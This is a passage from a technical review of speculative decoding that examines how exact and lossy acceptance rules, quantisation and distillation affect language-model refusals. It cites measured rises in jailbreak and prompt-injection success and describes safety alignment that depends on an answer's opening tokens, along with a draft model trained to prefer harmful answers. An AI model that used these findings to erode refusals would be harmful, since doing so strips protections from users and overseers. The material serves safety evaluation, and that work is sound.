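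Under this rule, no token's output probability can exceed p/ℓ. If q is above p/ℓ, the output probability is p/ℓ. If q is between p and p/ℓ, the output probability is q, and if q is below p, it lies between q and p. With ℓ = 0.5, the total probability of compliant openings can therefore at most double, however harmful the draft model is. The same factor applies at each position, so the probability of a particular ten-token passage could in principle grow by a factor of 2¹⁰. At temperature zero, lenience changes nothing, because every token except the target model's top choice has p = 0 and is always rejected.

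The ceiling depends on the exact form of the rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested a version that adds a constant to the ratio instead, so a token passes with probability min(1, p/q + ε). With ε = 0.2, "Sure" would pass 25% of the time and open 20% of answers, and even a token with p = 0 would pass one time in five.

### Learned judges

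A judge is a small trained classifier that can approve draft tokens that fail the ordinary acceptance test. When the draft model proposes a token more often than the target model would, that token appears with the draft model's probability, q, if the judge approves it and with the target model's probability, p, if it does not.

In the refusal example, a judge that approved only "The" would have little effect, with "Sorry" opening 86% of answers and "Sure" still opening 4%. If the judge approved only "Sure", then "Sure" would open 80% of answers. The formula sets no intermediate limit, so the result depends on what the judge has learned.

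Judge Decoding uses hand-labelled training examples, while AutoJudge creates its labels automatically. Where the two models disagree, AutoJudge inserts the draft model's token and lets the target model finish the answer. If the final answer is still right, it labels the disagreement unimportant. The judge in *Revisiting Lossy Verification* was trained on 7,473 school mathematics problems and 880 programming problems, which would not teach it that swapping "Sorry" for "Sure" is important.

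### Accepting any token in an allowed set

The second group of rules uses the target model's probabilities to list acceptable tokens, then keeps any draft token on the list. *Speculative cascades* (SpecCascade), in the version studied, allow every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. *Typical acceptance*, which Medusa uses, lowers its threshold when the target model's probabilities, p, are widely spread. It allows a token x if p(x) ≥ min(ε, √ε × e^(−H)), where H is the entropy of p, a measure of that spread.

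Both lists of allowed tokens come from existing sampling methods, min-p and η-sampling, which remove unlikely tokens and then sample from the rest in proportion to the target model's distribution p. The lossy rules use p only to choose the allowed tokens. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* gives the resulting output distribution as the draft model's distribution q, restricted to those tokens and rescaled to sum to 1.

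In the refusal example, the target model's top probability is 90%. A cutoff at 4% of that is 3.6%, just below the 4% probability of "Sure". This allows all three tokens, so the output follows the draft model's distribution, with 10% "Sorry" and 80% "Sure". A small increase in the cutoff, to 10% of the top probability, allows only "Sorry", so the system goes from mostly complying to always refusing.

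The study's experiments with speculative cascades used cuts of 10% or more, which would block "Sure" here. But on a borderline request where the target model gave "Sorry" 80% and "Sure" 15%, a 10% cut would allow both. At least 80% of answers would then open with "Sure", because the draft model proposes it that often.

With an ordinary sampled draft, the distortion disappears as q approaches p, but with drafters such as EAGLE-3 that propose a fixed list of candidates, it remains even if the drafter is excellent. The software always accepts the first candidate in the allowed set, so that token gets a probability of 100% at that position, even if it should appear only 60% of the time.

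### Limiting the divergence

Hao and Mou's own rule, Cactus, is an attempt to keep more drafts while limiting how far the output can drift. The operator sets a limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For each draft token, Cactus raises the target probability from p to

p + √(2δ × p × (1 − p)),

up to a maximum of 1. It scales the other tokens down to compensate, then runs the ordinary test and replacement step with the adjusted distribution. The adjustment depends on which token the draft model proposed, so the overall output matches none of the adjusted distributions. Hao and Mou prove that its divergence from p still has an upper limit, which falls to zero as δ does.

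The paper recommends no single value but mainly reports δ = 0.75 and δ = 1. With δ = 0.75, the probability of "Sure" gets a bonus of 0.24 and rises from 0.04 to 0.28, so it opens 28% of answers. The bonus is proportionally larger for rarer tokens. A probability of 1% can become 13%, and 0.1% can become 4%. KL divergence averages over the whole distribution, so it permits a large relative increase in the probability of a rare token. Lenience limits each token separately, so it is better at keeping rare compliant openings rare.

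Cactus gives no bonus to a token with p = 0. Hao and Mou used a top-p setting of 0.95 in their main experiments. In the refusal example, that setting would remove "Sure" before Cactus could raise its probability, because "Sorry" and "The" account for 96% of the total.

| Rule | Drafts kept | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20% | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Mixture, 80:20 | 36% | 74% | 19.2% | 6.8% |
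| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | 28% | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Judge that approves only "The" | 24% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Judge that approves only "Sure" | 96% | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Allowed set, cut at 4% | 100% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Allowed set, cut at 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cactus, δ = 0.75 | 48% | 62% | 28% | 10% |

### What the blended rules cost on ordinary tasks

*Revisiting Lossy Verification* compared the rules on 500 mathematics problems (MATH), 378 programming problems (MBPP+), 220 multilingual knowledge questions (INCLUDE) and 200 requests that required calls to software tools (BFCL). The largest target model, Qwen2.5-72B, was paired with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

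| Rule | MATH | MBPP+ | INCLUDE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 76.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 88.2 |
| Lenience, loosest setting | 74.5 | 75.1 | 67.4 | 88.7 |
| Mixture, 20% draft | 71.5 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| Mixture, 80% draft | 46.0 | 54.1 | 37.1 | 43.7 |
| Judge, strictest setting | 85.8 | 76.2 | 60.5 | 84.5 |
| Judge, loosest setting | 65.2 | 60.6 | 38.6 | 47.0 |

Mixing in the draft model at a 20% weight lowered the tool-call score by 17.5 points but barely raised the number of accepted draft tokens per round, from 8.73 to 8.76. Lenience stayed close to the exact rule throughout.

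To find out why, the researchers tested the parts of lenience separately on the programming problems. With only the ceiling at p/ℓ, scores stayed at 75.1–75.9%. With only the adjustment for tokens that the draft model underproposes, they fell to 50.3–66.1%. Most of the drop therefore came from tokens that the draft model greatly overproposes, as it does "Sure" in the refusal example.

The ceiling also works when combined with an allowed set. One such rule accepted 3.7% more draft tokens than the exact rule on the programming problems and had the same average score, 75.66%.

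The strictest judge scored more than nine points higher than the exact rule on mathematics and also accepted more tokens. A lossy rule can therefore improve a score, but this judge was trained mostly on mathematics, and its score on the multilingual questions fell by nearly eight points. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, the strictest setting raised the mathematics score from 74.0% to 77.0% but lowered the tool-call score from 80.5% to 53.0%.

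Training data made a large difference. A judge trained on nine parts mathematics to one part programming averaged 88.0% on tool calls, almost the same as the exact rule. With the proportions reversed, the average was 63.0%, and the judge also did worse on programming. (Each combination of training mix and setting had only one run.)

Accepting more tokens did not always make output faster. With the 72-billion-parameter target, the mixture with 80% draft weight accepted 10.1 tokens per round on mathematics, compared with 8.0 for the exact rule, but produced 4.65 tokens a second, compared with 4.67. With the smaller Llama pair, however, the loosest lenience setting raised the speed from 67 to 83 tokens a second.

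### What allowed sets cost

Developers of allowed-set rules have reported scores that match or beat the exact rule's. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* attributes much of this to the allowed set itself. Removing unlikely tokens often helps on tasks with one right answer, which would also explain why Medusa and Hydra beat the exact methods in the temperature-1 test described earlier. A fair baseline is exact verification with the target model sampling from the same kind of allowed set.

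The table compares each lossy rule with its matched baseline on Llama 3.1 8B, using EAGLE-3 drafts at temperature 0.7. All scores below the first row are averages over five settings.

| Rule | MATH | MBPP+ | INCLUDE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all tokens allowed | 73.20 | 59.30 | 35.50 | 86.00 |
| Exact, min-p | 76.88 | 61.80 | 37.00 | 86.60 |
| Speculative cascade | 76.16 | 60.74 | 33.27 | 85.40 |
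| Exact, η-sampling | 76.12 | 62.17 | 36.73 | 86.30 |
| Typical acceptance | 69.84 | 56.88 | 27.91 | 81.40 |

On every benchmark, the best setting for typical acceptance scored below the worst setting for η-sampling, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But typical acceptance generated mathematics answers 16% faster. Speculative cascades lowered scores much less than typical acceptance did.

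The pattern was less clear with Qwen3-8B as the target model. Typical acceptance averaged 80.0% on tool calls, compared with 85.0% for η-sampling, but it scored higher on programming and the multilingual questions. Its programming score jumped from 49.2% to 70.1% between two neighbouring threshold settings, which is hard to explain by such a small change.

With ordinary drafts instead of EAGLE-3, the gaps were mostly small. For speculative cascades, the gap from the matched baseline grew as the problems got harder, from 0.38 points on school mathematics to 6.67 on AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the larger gap would equal two problems on one year's set.

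Individual errors show how the draft model's preferences reach the output. In one tool-call task, the software required a formula in Python notation, `x**2`. The target model wrote it that way, but with speculative cascades the system output the draft model's `x^2`, which the grader marked wrong. This happened 14 times across the settings and random seeds tested, always in the same direction. The target model must have given `^` enough probability to put it on the list, and the system then followed the draft model's preference.

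### How well Cactus did

Hao and Mou tested Cactus on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA). On GSM8K, with Qwen3-14B as the target, a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model and 20 tokens per draft, setting δ to 0.75 raised the average number of accepted tokens from 5.11 to 7.15. The scores were 91.9% with the exact rule and 92.2% with Cactus.

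On GPQA, Cactus scored 45.5% against 40.9% for the exact rule with the 14-billion-parameter target, but 40.0% against 42.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. GPQA has about 200 questions, so these gaps are nine questions in Cactus's favour and six against it, and neither is good evidence of a real difference.

When Cactus and simple mixing both accepted about 90% of drafts on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Cactus scored above 86% and mixing below 72%. But Cactus needed δ = 10,000 to accept that many. At that setting, the formula always accepts a drafted token if the target model gives it a probability of at least about 1 in 20,000, so the bound no longer prevents any change that matters. In the refusal example, the output would follow the draft model's distribution, and 80% of answers would open with "Sure". A system could lose its refusals this way and still do well on GSM8K, so the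 high score is not evidence that the bound preserves safety behaviour.

### Measured effects on refusals

*Revisiting Lossy Verification* did not measure refusals. It excluded open-ended dialogue to keep to tasks with answers that a program could check. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the safety of six lossy rules on 200 *jailbreak* prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, and 200 *prompt injections*, which hide an attacker's instructions in material a model is asked to process. They set the temperature to zero and used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each attack had succeeded.

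Zhang and colleagues report how much of the performance gap between the draft and target models each rule preserves. A value of 1 means the system does as well as the target model, and 0 means it does only as well as the draft model. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the average over all six rules and their settings was 0.78 on jailbreaks and 0.93 on school mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.68 and 0.92.

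In plain percentages, the differences are larger, because the draft models were far worse at resisting attacks than at mathematics.

| | Jailbreaks that succeed: target alone | With lossy rules | Mathematics score: target alone | With lossy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 26% | 93% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 34% | 82% | 79% |

An operator who checked only the mathematics score would see it fall by about three points and could easily miss the rise in successful attacks. These averages include some very loose settings, so they do not describe a typical deployment.

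The exact rule is a check on the measurement, because at temperature zero it should reproduce the target model's text except where tokens are nearly tied. With Qwen3-8B, about 9% of jailbreaks succeeded under the exact rule, close to the target model's 10.5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, about 16% succeeded, which is 15 more attacks out of 200 than with the target model alone. Rounding, inconsistent judging or a software error could explain the gap. A gap of that size between a lossy rule and the target model therefore cannot safely be attributed to the rule. The average of 34% is above the target model's rate by much more than that.

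The share of jailbreaks allowed depended heavily on the rule. Speculative cascades allowed about 41% with Qwen3-8B and 37% with Llama 3.1 8B, while the MARS rule allowed 11% and 23%, respectively. MARS accepts a draft token only if the target model scores it highest, or scores it second and close to the highest. In the refusal example, no other token scores close to "Sorry", so MARS would replace any other draft token with "Sorry".

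With Qwen3-8B, the lossy rules raised the average speedup on jailbreaks from 1.05 with the exact rule to 1.54, but on school mathematics only from 1.81 to 1.82. The draft and target models differed on whether to comply with jailbreaks, and the lossy rules saved time by accepting draft tokens that the target model would have replaced. They saved little time on mathematics because the two models already chose the same token in most cases.

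### Finding out which rule is running

A setting's name does not reliably show whether its acceptance rule is exact. Kadadekar's temperature-zero safety test compared two vLLM settings, "strict" and "probabilistic", and described the second as typical acceptance. But with bedeks's proposed repair, "probabilistic" only supplies the draft model's probabilities to the ordinary rejection sampler, which vLLM documents as strictly following Leviathan and colleagues' algorithm. Without the repair, the sampler uses the fallback described earlier, which also appears to be exact. The test of "probabilistic" was therefore probably another test of an exact rule, and its finding of no change in safety is weak evidence about lossy rules.

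Other software openly offers lossy rules. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig*, a settings page for the company's serving software, lists a relaxed acceptance option, off by default, for a model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before its answer. Limiting a lossy rule to the thinking would still not guarantee an unchanged answer, because the target model's answer depends on its thinking, and different reasoning can change whether it refuses.

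## What does an unchanged distribution imply for refusals and other safety-trained behaviour?

For a given prompt, the probability of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as refusals. Yin and colleagues prove that an exact system gives each whole output the same probability as the target model alone, so the probability of a refusal is also the same. This applies equally to harmful answers, biased answers and any other category. It holds whether a keyword list, a human reader or another language model does the scoring, as long as the score depends only on the text.

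This equality holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks and prompts that nobody has tested. An attacker who sends the same jailbreak 100 times has the same chance of getting at least one harmful answer with or without a draft model, because each attempt is an independent sample from the same distribution in both cases.

The same applies to conversations. If the first reply has the target model's distribution and the user's next message depends only on the text so far, then the second prompt has the same distribution as it would without speculative decoding, and so does the second reply.

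Cho and colleagues stress that exactness holds for any draft distribution. Refusal rates therefore stay the same even if the draft model has no safety training, or if an attacker has trained it to produce harmful answers.

### Carrying over a safety evaluation

Suppose developers test the target model on 1,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from a large collection, and it complies with none of them. They can be 95% confident that its compliance rate on the whole collection is below about 0.3%. The same limit applies to the exact accelerated system without a new test, because both have the same compliance rate.

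Some evaluations compare averages across prompts instead of counting bad answers. A bias test, for example, might compare how favourably a model describes job applicants with different names. If the output distribution is unchanged, these averages are unchanged too, and so is the share of answers that a separate safety filter would block.

An evaluation carries over only if the deployed target model has the same weights, prompt template and sampling settings as the model the developers tested. The prompt template is the fixed text the software puts around a user's message, including any standing instructions from the operator. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes how trying many combinations of three sampling settings, temperature, top-k and top-p, can produce harmful answers from a model that normally refuses. An evaluation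 at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence about a service that runs at temperature 1, whether or not the service uses a draft model.

### When the match is only approximate

On real hardware, the match is close but not exact because of rounding. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all preceding texts, between the system's next-token distribution and the target model's. *Nucleus Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses the maximal coupling described earlier to show how much these errors can add up over an answer.

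Imagine generating two answers side by side, one from each distribution, with the random draws arranged so that the answers agree as often as possible. While the two texts are identical, their next tokens differ with probability at most ε. The probability that the texts are still identical after T tokens is therefore at least (1 − ε)^T. If one answer is a refusal and the other is not, the texts must differ, so the probability of a refusal, or of any other event, can change by at most

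1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

With ε = 0.00001, the change is at most one percentage point for T = 1,000 and about 9.5 points for T = 10,000. T includes any reasoning tokens the model writes before its answer.

A change of one percentage point can still be large for a rare failure. If the target model complies with 0.1% of harmful requests, an increase of one percentage point would raise that to 1.1%, which is 11 times the original rate. In the evaluation example, the upper limit on the compliance rate would rise from 0.3% to 1.3%. Keeping the change below 0.01 percentage points over 1,000 tokens would require an ε of 0.0000001.

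These values of ε are illustrative, not measured. Chordiya's largest rounding shifts could move probabilities by up to five percentage points at a position with several plausible tokens. If that happened at every position, the limit Tε would reach 100% after 20 tokens, making it useless. But where the target model gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the same rounding shift changes that probability by at most about 0.02 percentage points.

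*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves a version of the bound that uses average errors instead of the worst case. The distance between two distributions over whole answers is at most the expected sum of the per-token distances, measured along answers drawn from either distribution. To estimate the effect of rounding, an operator could generate answers with the target model alone, rescore them in passes of the size speculative decoding uses, and add up the differences.

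Both versions still assume that every error raises the probability of the same event. Rounding errors are likely to raise the probability of refusal on some prompts and lower it on others, so they partly cancel when averaged over prompts. But a software error that lets an unsafe draft model influence the output could raise compliance on many prompts.

The bound gives little reassurance about lossy rules. *Nucleus Speculative Decoding* proposes a rule under which any increase in the acceptance rate at a position equals the total variation distance introduced there. Accepting one more draft token in every 100 therefore makes ε equal to 0.01, and after 100 tokens the bound allows a change of up to 63 percentage points.

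The bound is also uninformative at temperature zero if rounding changes the text. Greedy decoding gives all the probability to one answer, so if the answer changes by even a single word, the total variation distance is 1, as *TriSpec* (2026) notes. An operator can instead measure the share of prompts that get a different answer, because the refusal rate can't change by more than that share. In van den Bosch's comparison, about 6% of the outputs changed, so the rate of any behaviour could have changed by at most about six percentage points. The actual change would probably be much smaller, because replacing one nearly tied word with another rarely turns a refusal into a harmful answer.

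### Why errors in the first tokens matter most

The limit Tε treats every position alike. Zhang and colleagues derive a more informative limit by weighting the error at each position by its *sensitivity*. A position's sensitivity is the most that the choice of token there can change the expected final score, if the target model writes the rest of the answer. The average score changes by at most the sum of error times sensitivity over all positions.

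Suppose the target model complies 96% of the time after "Sure" and 1% of the time after "Sorry", and no other first token gives a rate outside that range. The sensitivity of the first position is then 0.95, so an error of 0.01 there could change the compliance rate by up to 0.95 percentage points. If no choice of the 200th token could change the probability of compliance by more than 0.02, the same error there could change the rate by at most 0.02 percentage points.

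Calculating the sensitivities exactly is impractical because it requires working out how the answer might continue after every possible token at every position. Zhang and colleagues did measure the errors that lossy rules introduce, which were also largest near the start of the answer.

Qi and colleagues had already shown that the opening words of an answer strongly affect whether it is harmful. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model that had only learned to predict text gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%.

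The effect also worked in reverse. When the researchers started the safety-trained models' answers with text from a harmful answer, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening got longer. They call this weakness *shallow safety alignment*, because safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a prewritten refusal and a prewritten harmful answer, and measured the probability that two models without safety training gave to each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5. A model that has only learned to predict text can therefore continue a refusal quite well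 once the refusal has begun.

In ordinary training on example answers, the push to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's current probability. The push is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Training on refusals therefore mostly changes the opening of an answer, where refusal is still unlikely. Lyu and colleagues prove this when later tokens are almost certain. A later token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half the maximum push, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in their theorem.

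### When the decisive token comes later

Training affects how much a refusal depends on its opening. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained several models on safety examples with the refusal sentence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. In a fourth version, they removed the refusal sentence and kept only the explanation of why the request was harmful. All four versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% or 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set.

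The model can therefore learn to refuse without a stock opening phrase, but its first words may still determine whether it refuses. In one example, the model trained only on explanations began its answer with "It is highly illegal and dangerous", which signals a refusal as clearly as "Sorry" does.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request, then a token that marks its decision. The next-token probabilities of this model and a version without the safety training differed most around the decision token, not at the start of the answer.

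In reasoning models, the start of the visible answer may also be a sensitive position, even when thousands of tokens come before it. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal state whether it was going to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimated chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no fall.

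*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can still distinguish harmful from harmless content deep into an answer. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at various points in the answer and examined the internal state at the marker. An operator who uses an approximate rule therefore can't assume that errors are harmless after some fixed number of tokens. An exact rule introduces no error at any position, so the operator doesn't need to find the sensitive ones.

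### Failures that carry over too

Exact speculative decoding preserves both the target model's refusals and its safety failures. If a jailbreak succeeds against the target model 30% of the time, it also succeeds 30% of the time against the accelerated system, even if the draft model alone would always refuse. If an attacker has trained the target model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the accelerated system misbehaves just as often.

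Speculative decoding also preserves unnecessary refusals. Kim and Kim's Llama model trained with the refusal sentence at the beginning properly answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The version trained only on explanations properly answered 71%. Using the explanation-only version as the draft model would leave the other model's figure at 39%.

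Any gaps in the target model's evaluation also remain. If developers tested the model only on single questions in English, they know that the accelerated system matches it in long conversations and other languages, but not how the model behaves in those cases.

The timing leaks described earlier remain possible as well, because the guarantee covers only the text.

### Compression changes the target model itself

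Operators also save time and memory by compressing the target model. *Quantisation* stores its weights with fewer bits, *pruning* removes some of the weights, and *distillation* trains a new, usually smaller model on a larger one's outputs. All three change p, so safety results from the original model do not automatically apply to the compressed one.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised versions of six models with higher-precision versions of the same models. In ten of the 45, refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while BERTScore, a standard quality score that measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer, changed by no more than about two points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods that store weights in 4 bits. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

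| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Milder quantisation did much less harm. With formats that use roughly five to eight bits per weight, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points, as scored by a language model. Refusal rates fell most in the smallest models, and no model had more than about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. A second language model relabelled 11,470 of the answers and agreed with the first on about 90% of them. All ten cases remained under the second model's labels.

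*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that quantisation can accidentally strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, and that the effect does not grow steadily with the amount of compression. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even generic disturbances to a model, including quantisation errors, may degrade its safety behaviour.

Quantisation changes the model's weights, and these changes are the same in every pass, so they can shift refusals in the same direction on many prompts. The rounding differences in speculative decoding are much smaller and vary between passes.

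There is less evidence on pruning. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used pruning to identify neurons critical to safety, so the effect of pruning on refusals probably depends on which weights it removes.

Distilled models can refuse far fewer harmful requests than safety-trained models of the same size. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) measured refusals on 323 harmful requests at temperature zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98.4% of them, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, refused 45.4%. Distillation alone may not explain the gap, because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

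Replacing the first Llama model with the distilled one would lower the refusal rate on these requests from 98.4% to 45.4%. Using the distilled model as a draft model, with an exact rule and the first model as the target, would keep the rate at 98.4%, apart from any near-ties that rounding changed. (The models are the same size, so this pairing would save no time.) Swapping their roles would give 45.4%, even though the draft model would then refuse more often on its own than the target.

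If the operator quantises the target model, an exact rule reproduces the quantised model's behaviour, including any loss of refusals. The relevant safety evaluation is then one that tests the quantised weights. For example, *Q-resafe* (2025) measures how often harmful instructions succeed before and after quantisation. If the operator quantises only the draft model, the target model's existing evaluation still applies.

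## What have tests of safety behaviour under speculative decoding found?

Two studies from 2026 measured refusals with and without exact speculative decoding, both at temperature zero. In the larger study, refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests were the same either way, even with a draft model that the researcher had trained to prefer harmful answers. The other study found mostly small differences, plus a larger one that nobody has explained. Sampling at higher temperatures, where the acceptance rule is more complicated, is still almost untested.

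### How Kadadekar compared the outputs

Kadadekar ran three target models on vLLM 0.19, each paired with a draft model: Llama 3.2 3B with a draft model of 1 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 3B with one of 1.5 billion, and Qwen2.5 1.5B with one of 0.5 billion. Each pair answered 953 prompts from six tests.

| Test | Prompts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100 | Refusal of openly harmful requests |
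| Jailbreaks collected for the study | 120 | Resistance to attempts to get round refusals |
| BBQ | 198 | Reliance on social stereotypes |
| TruthfulQA | 50 | Repetition of common false beliefs |
| MMLU | 285 | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects |
| ARC-Challenge | 200 | School science |

Pattern-matching software scored the answers. In the main part of the study, the language model Gemma 3 12B also scored them, without being told which setup had produced each one.

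Kadadekar reports 16,783 paired samples in the main part of the study, but this is the total number of outputs: 4,765 answers from the five models running alone, 5,718 from two acceptance settings on the full set of prompts, and 6,300 from a subset of 420 safety prompts at five draft lengths. Follow-up runs added 48,072 outputs on the same prompts. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt mostly produces the same answer, so the study has far fewer independent observations than outputs.

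### How often the text and the scores changed

With vLLM's "strict" setting, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.66%) matched the target model's own output byte for byte. Kadadekar attributes the 267 mismatches to rounding. Ten of the mismatches changed the score on a safety test, and one changed the score on a knowledge test.

Kadadekar reports that the ten changes were 0.35% of all comparisons. The more relevant figure is 0.7%, their share of the 1,404 comparisons that used safety prompts. Even if all ten had been in the same direction, the average safety score would have moved by only 0.7 percentage points. On AdvBench, the refusal rates were 79% for the Llama target and 97% and 98% for the two Qwen targets, both with and without a draft model.

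### A draft model trained to prefer harmful answers

Kadadekar then tried to make the draft model as unsafe as possible. Anthropic has published a collection of paired answers in which people marked the less harmful one as better. Kadadekar took 12,800 of these pairs and trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model to prefer the answers that people had rejected. When run alone on AdvBench requests, the retrained model refused 2% of the time, while the original had refused 93%.

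The 3-billion-parameter target refused 79% of the time, so the original draft model was more cautious than the target and the retrained one was far less cautious. All 4,006 outputs were identical with either draft model, and the refusal rate on AdvBench stayed at 79%. If the draft model's preferences had affected the answers, switching to the retrained one should have lowered that rate. Using a third draft model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, also produced identical text.

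vLLM's design explains this result. At temperature zero, its acceptance code writes the target model's top token into the output at each position, then compares it with the draft token to decide whether to continue to the next position. The code never copies a draft token into the output, so the harmful draft model could not have affected the text unless something else in the software was faulty.

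The experiment is a good check for some of those faults. If the server had failed to erase rejected tokens from its stored record of the text, the two draft models would have left different rejected tokens behind, and at least some of the answers would probably have differed. Kadadekar also presents the result as a check that a real server behaves as the theorem requires, rather than as a discovery.

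The text would also be identical if the server had mistakenly kept using the original draft model. Acceptance rates could rule this out, because a draft model that proposes compliance should have more of its tokens rejected on requests that the target refuses. Kadadekar's software recorded the acceptance rate for each request by reading the server's counters before and after the request. This suggests that requests ran one at a time, in which case the study could not have detected errors that appear only when requests are batched.

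### How small a change the study could rule out

To pass Kadadekar's screen, a system has to meet two numerical criteria. One is a limit of 0.1 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two rates, a and b:

h = 2 arcsin √a − 2 arcsin √b.

A value of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about five percentage points when the rates are near 50%, and about four when they are near 80%. The other criterion is an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out a change of 3 percentage points or more in either direction. The byte comparison determines only whether a pass counts as "strong" or "moderate".

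Kadadekar chose the limit of 0.1 after seeing the data, and acknowledges this as a weakness. Kadadekar based it on 17 comparisons of AdvBench refusal rates. Sixteen showed no difference, and in the other the rate fell from 79% to 78%, an h of 0.024, which is about a quarter of the limit. Kadadekar also repeated the calculation with seven comparisons held back, but all seven had a difference of zero, so this was not much of a test of the limit. The choice matters little, because the results would also pass at the looser, conventional value of 0.2.

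The equivalence tests are harder to accept. Kadadekar reports that 25 of the 27 main comparisons passed. The two exceptions were on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where both setups scored 100% and the formula broke down. (Models this small do not normally get every question right on these tests, so the scorer may have been measuring something other than correct answers.)

An ordinary equivalence test that treats the two setups as separate samples could not pass at a margin of 3 points with 100 prompts and a refusal rate of 79%. Even if the two measured rates were equal, the uncertainty in the difference would be more than nine points either way. Kadadekar also estimates that a single comparison could miss any shift smaller than 7.4 to 8.3 points. Pooling the follow-up runs nominally lowers this to about 4.3 points, but some of those runs differ only in their random seed and produced identical text,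 so the repeats add no information.

Counting changed answers makes better use of the data, because both setups received the same prompts. Scores changed in 10 of 1,404 comparisons, so the rate of such changes is below about 1.3% with 95% confidence, if the comparisons are independent. The average safety score can't change by more than the share of answers whose scores change, so its limit is also about 1.3 points, much tighter than 7 or 8. This limit applies only to prompts like these, served by this version of the software at temperature zero.

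### A different number format and a larger model

Kadadekar's main runs used fp16, a 16-bit number format. A follow-up switched all three pairs to bf16, which has fewer significant digits. According to the paper's abstract, 36–53% of outputs changed, but according to the detailed results, 36–53% stayed identical. The detailed results are probably right, since they include a figure for each pair (39.92%, 36.15% and 52.70%). If so, 47–64% of outputs changed.

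| Percentage scored as safe or truthful, fp16 → bf16 | AdvBench | Jailbreaks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.0 → 78.0 | 58.3 → 57.5 | 56.0 → 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.0 → 97.0 | 40.8 → 43.5 | 48.0 → 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98.0 → 98.0 | 57.5 → 59.3 | 51.0 → 48.6 |

Some rates rose and others fell, as small rounding differences would tend to cause. Kadadekar inspected 600 of the changed outputs and found mostly synonyms and rephrasings, with no change in whether the model refused. The AdvBench result for Llama shows that this did change for at least one answer outside those 600.

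All nine comparisons supposedly passed the equivalence test, including the 2.7-point rise on jailbreaks. A valid test would need nearly 8,000 prompts to rule out a 3-point change after observing one of 2.7 points, even in the most favourable case, where every changed answer moved in the same direction. The jailbreak test used 120 prompts, so "pass" seems to mean only that the observed change was smaller than 3 points. The comparison also provides little evidence about speculative decoding itself, because the baseline used a different number format.

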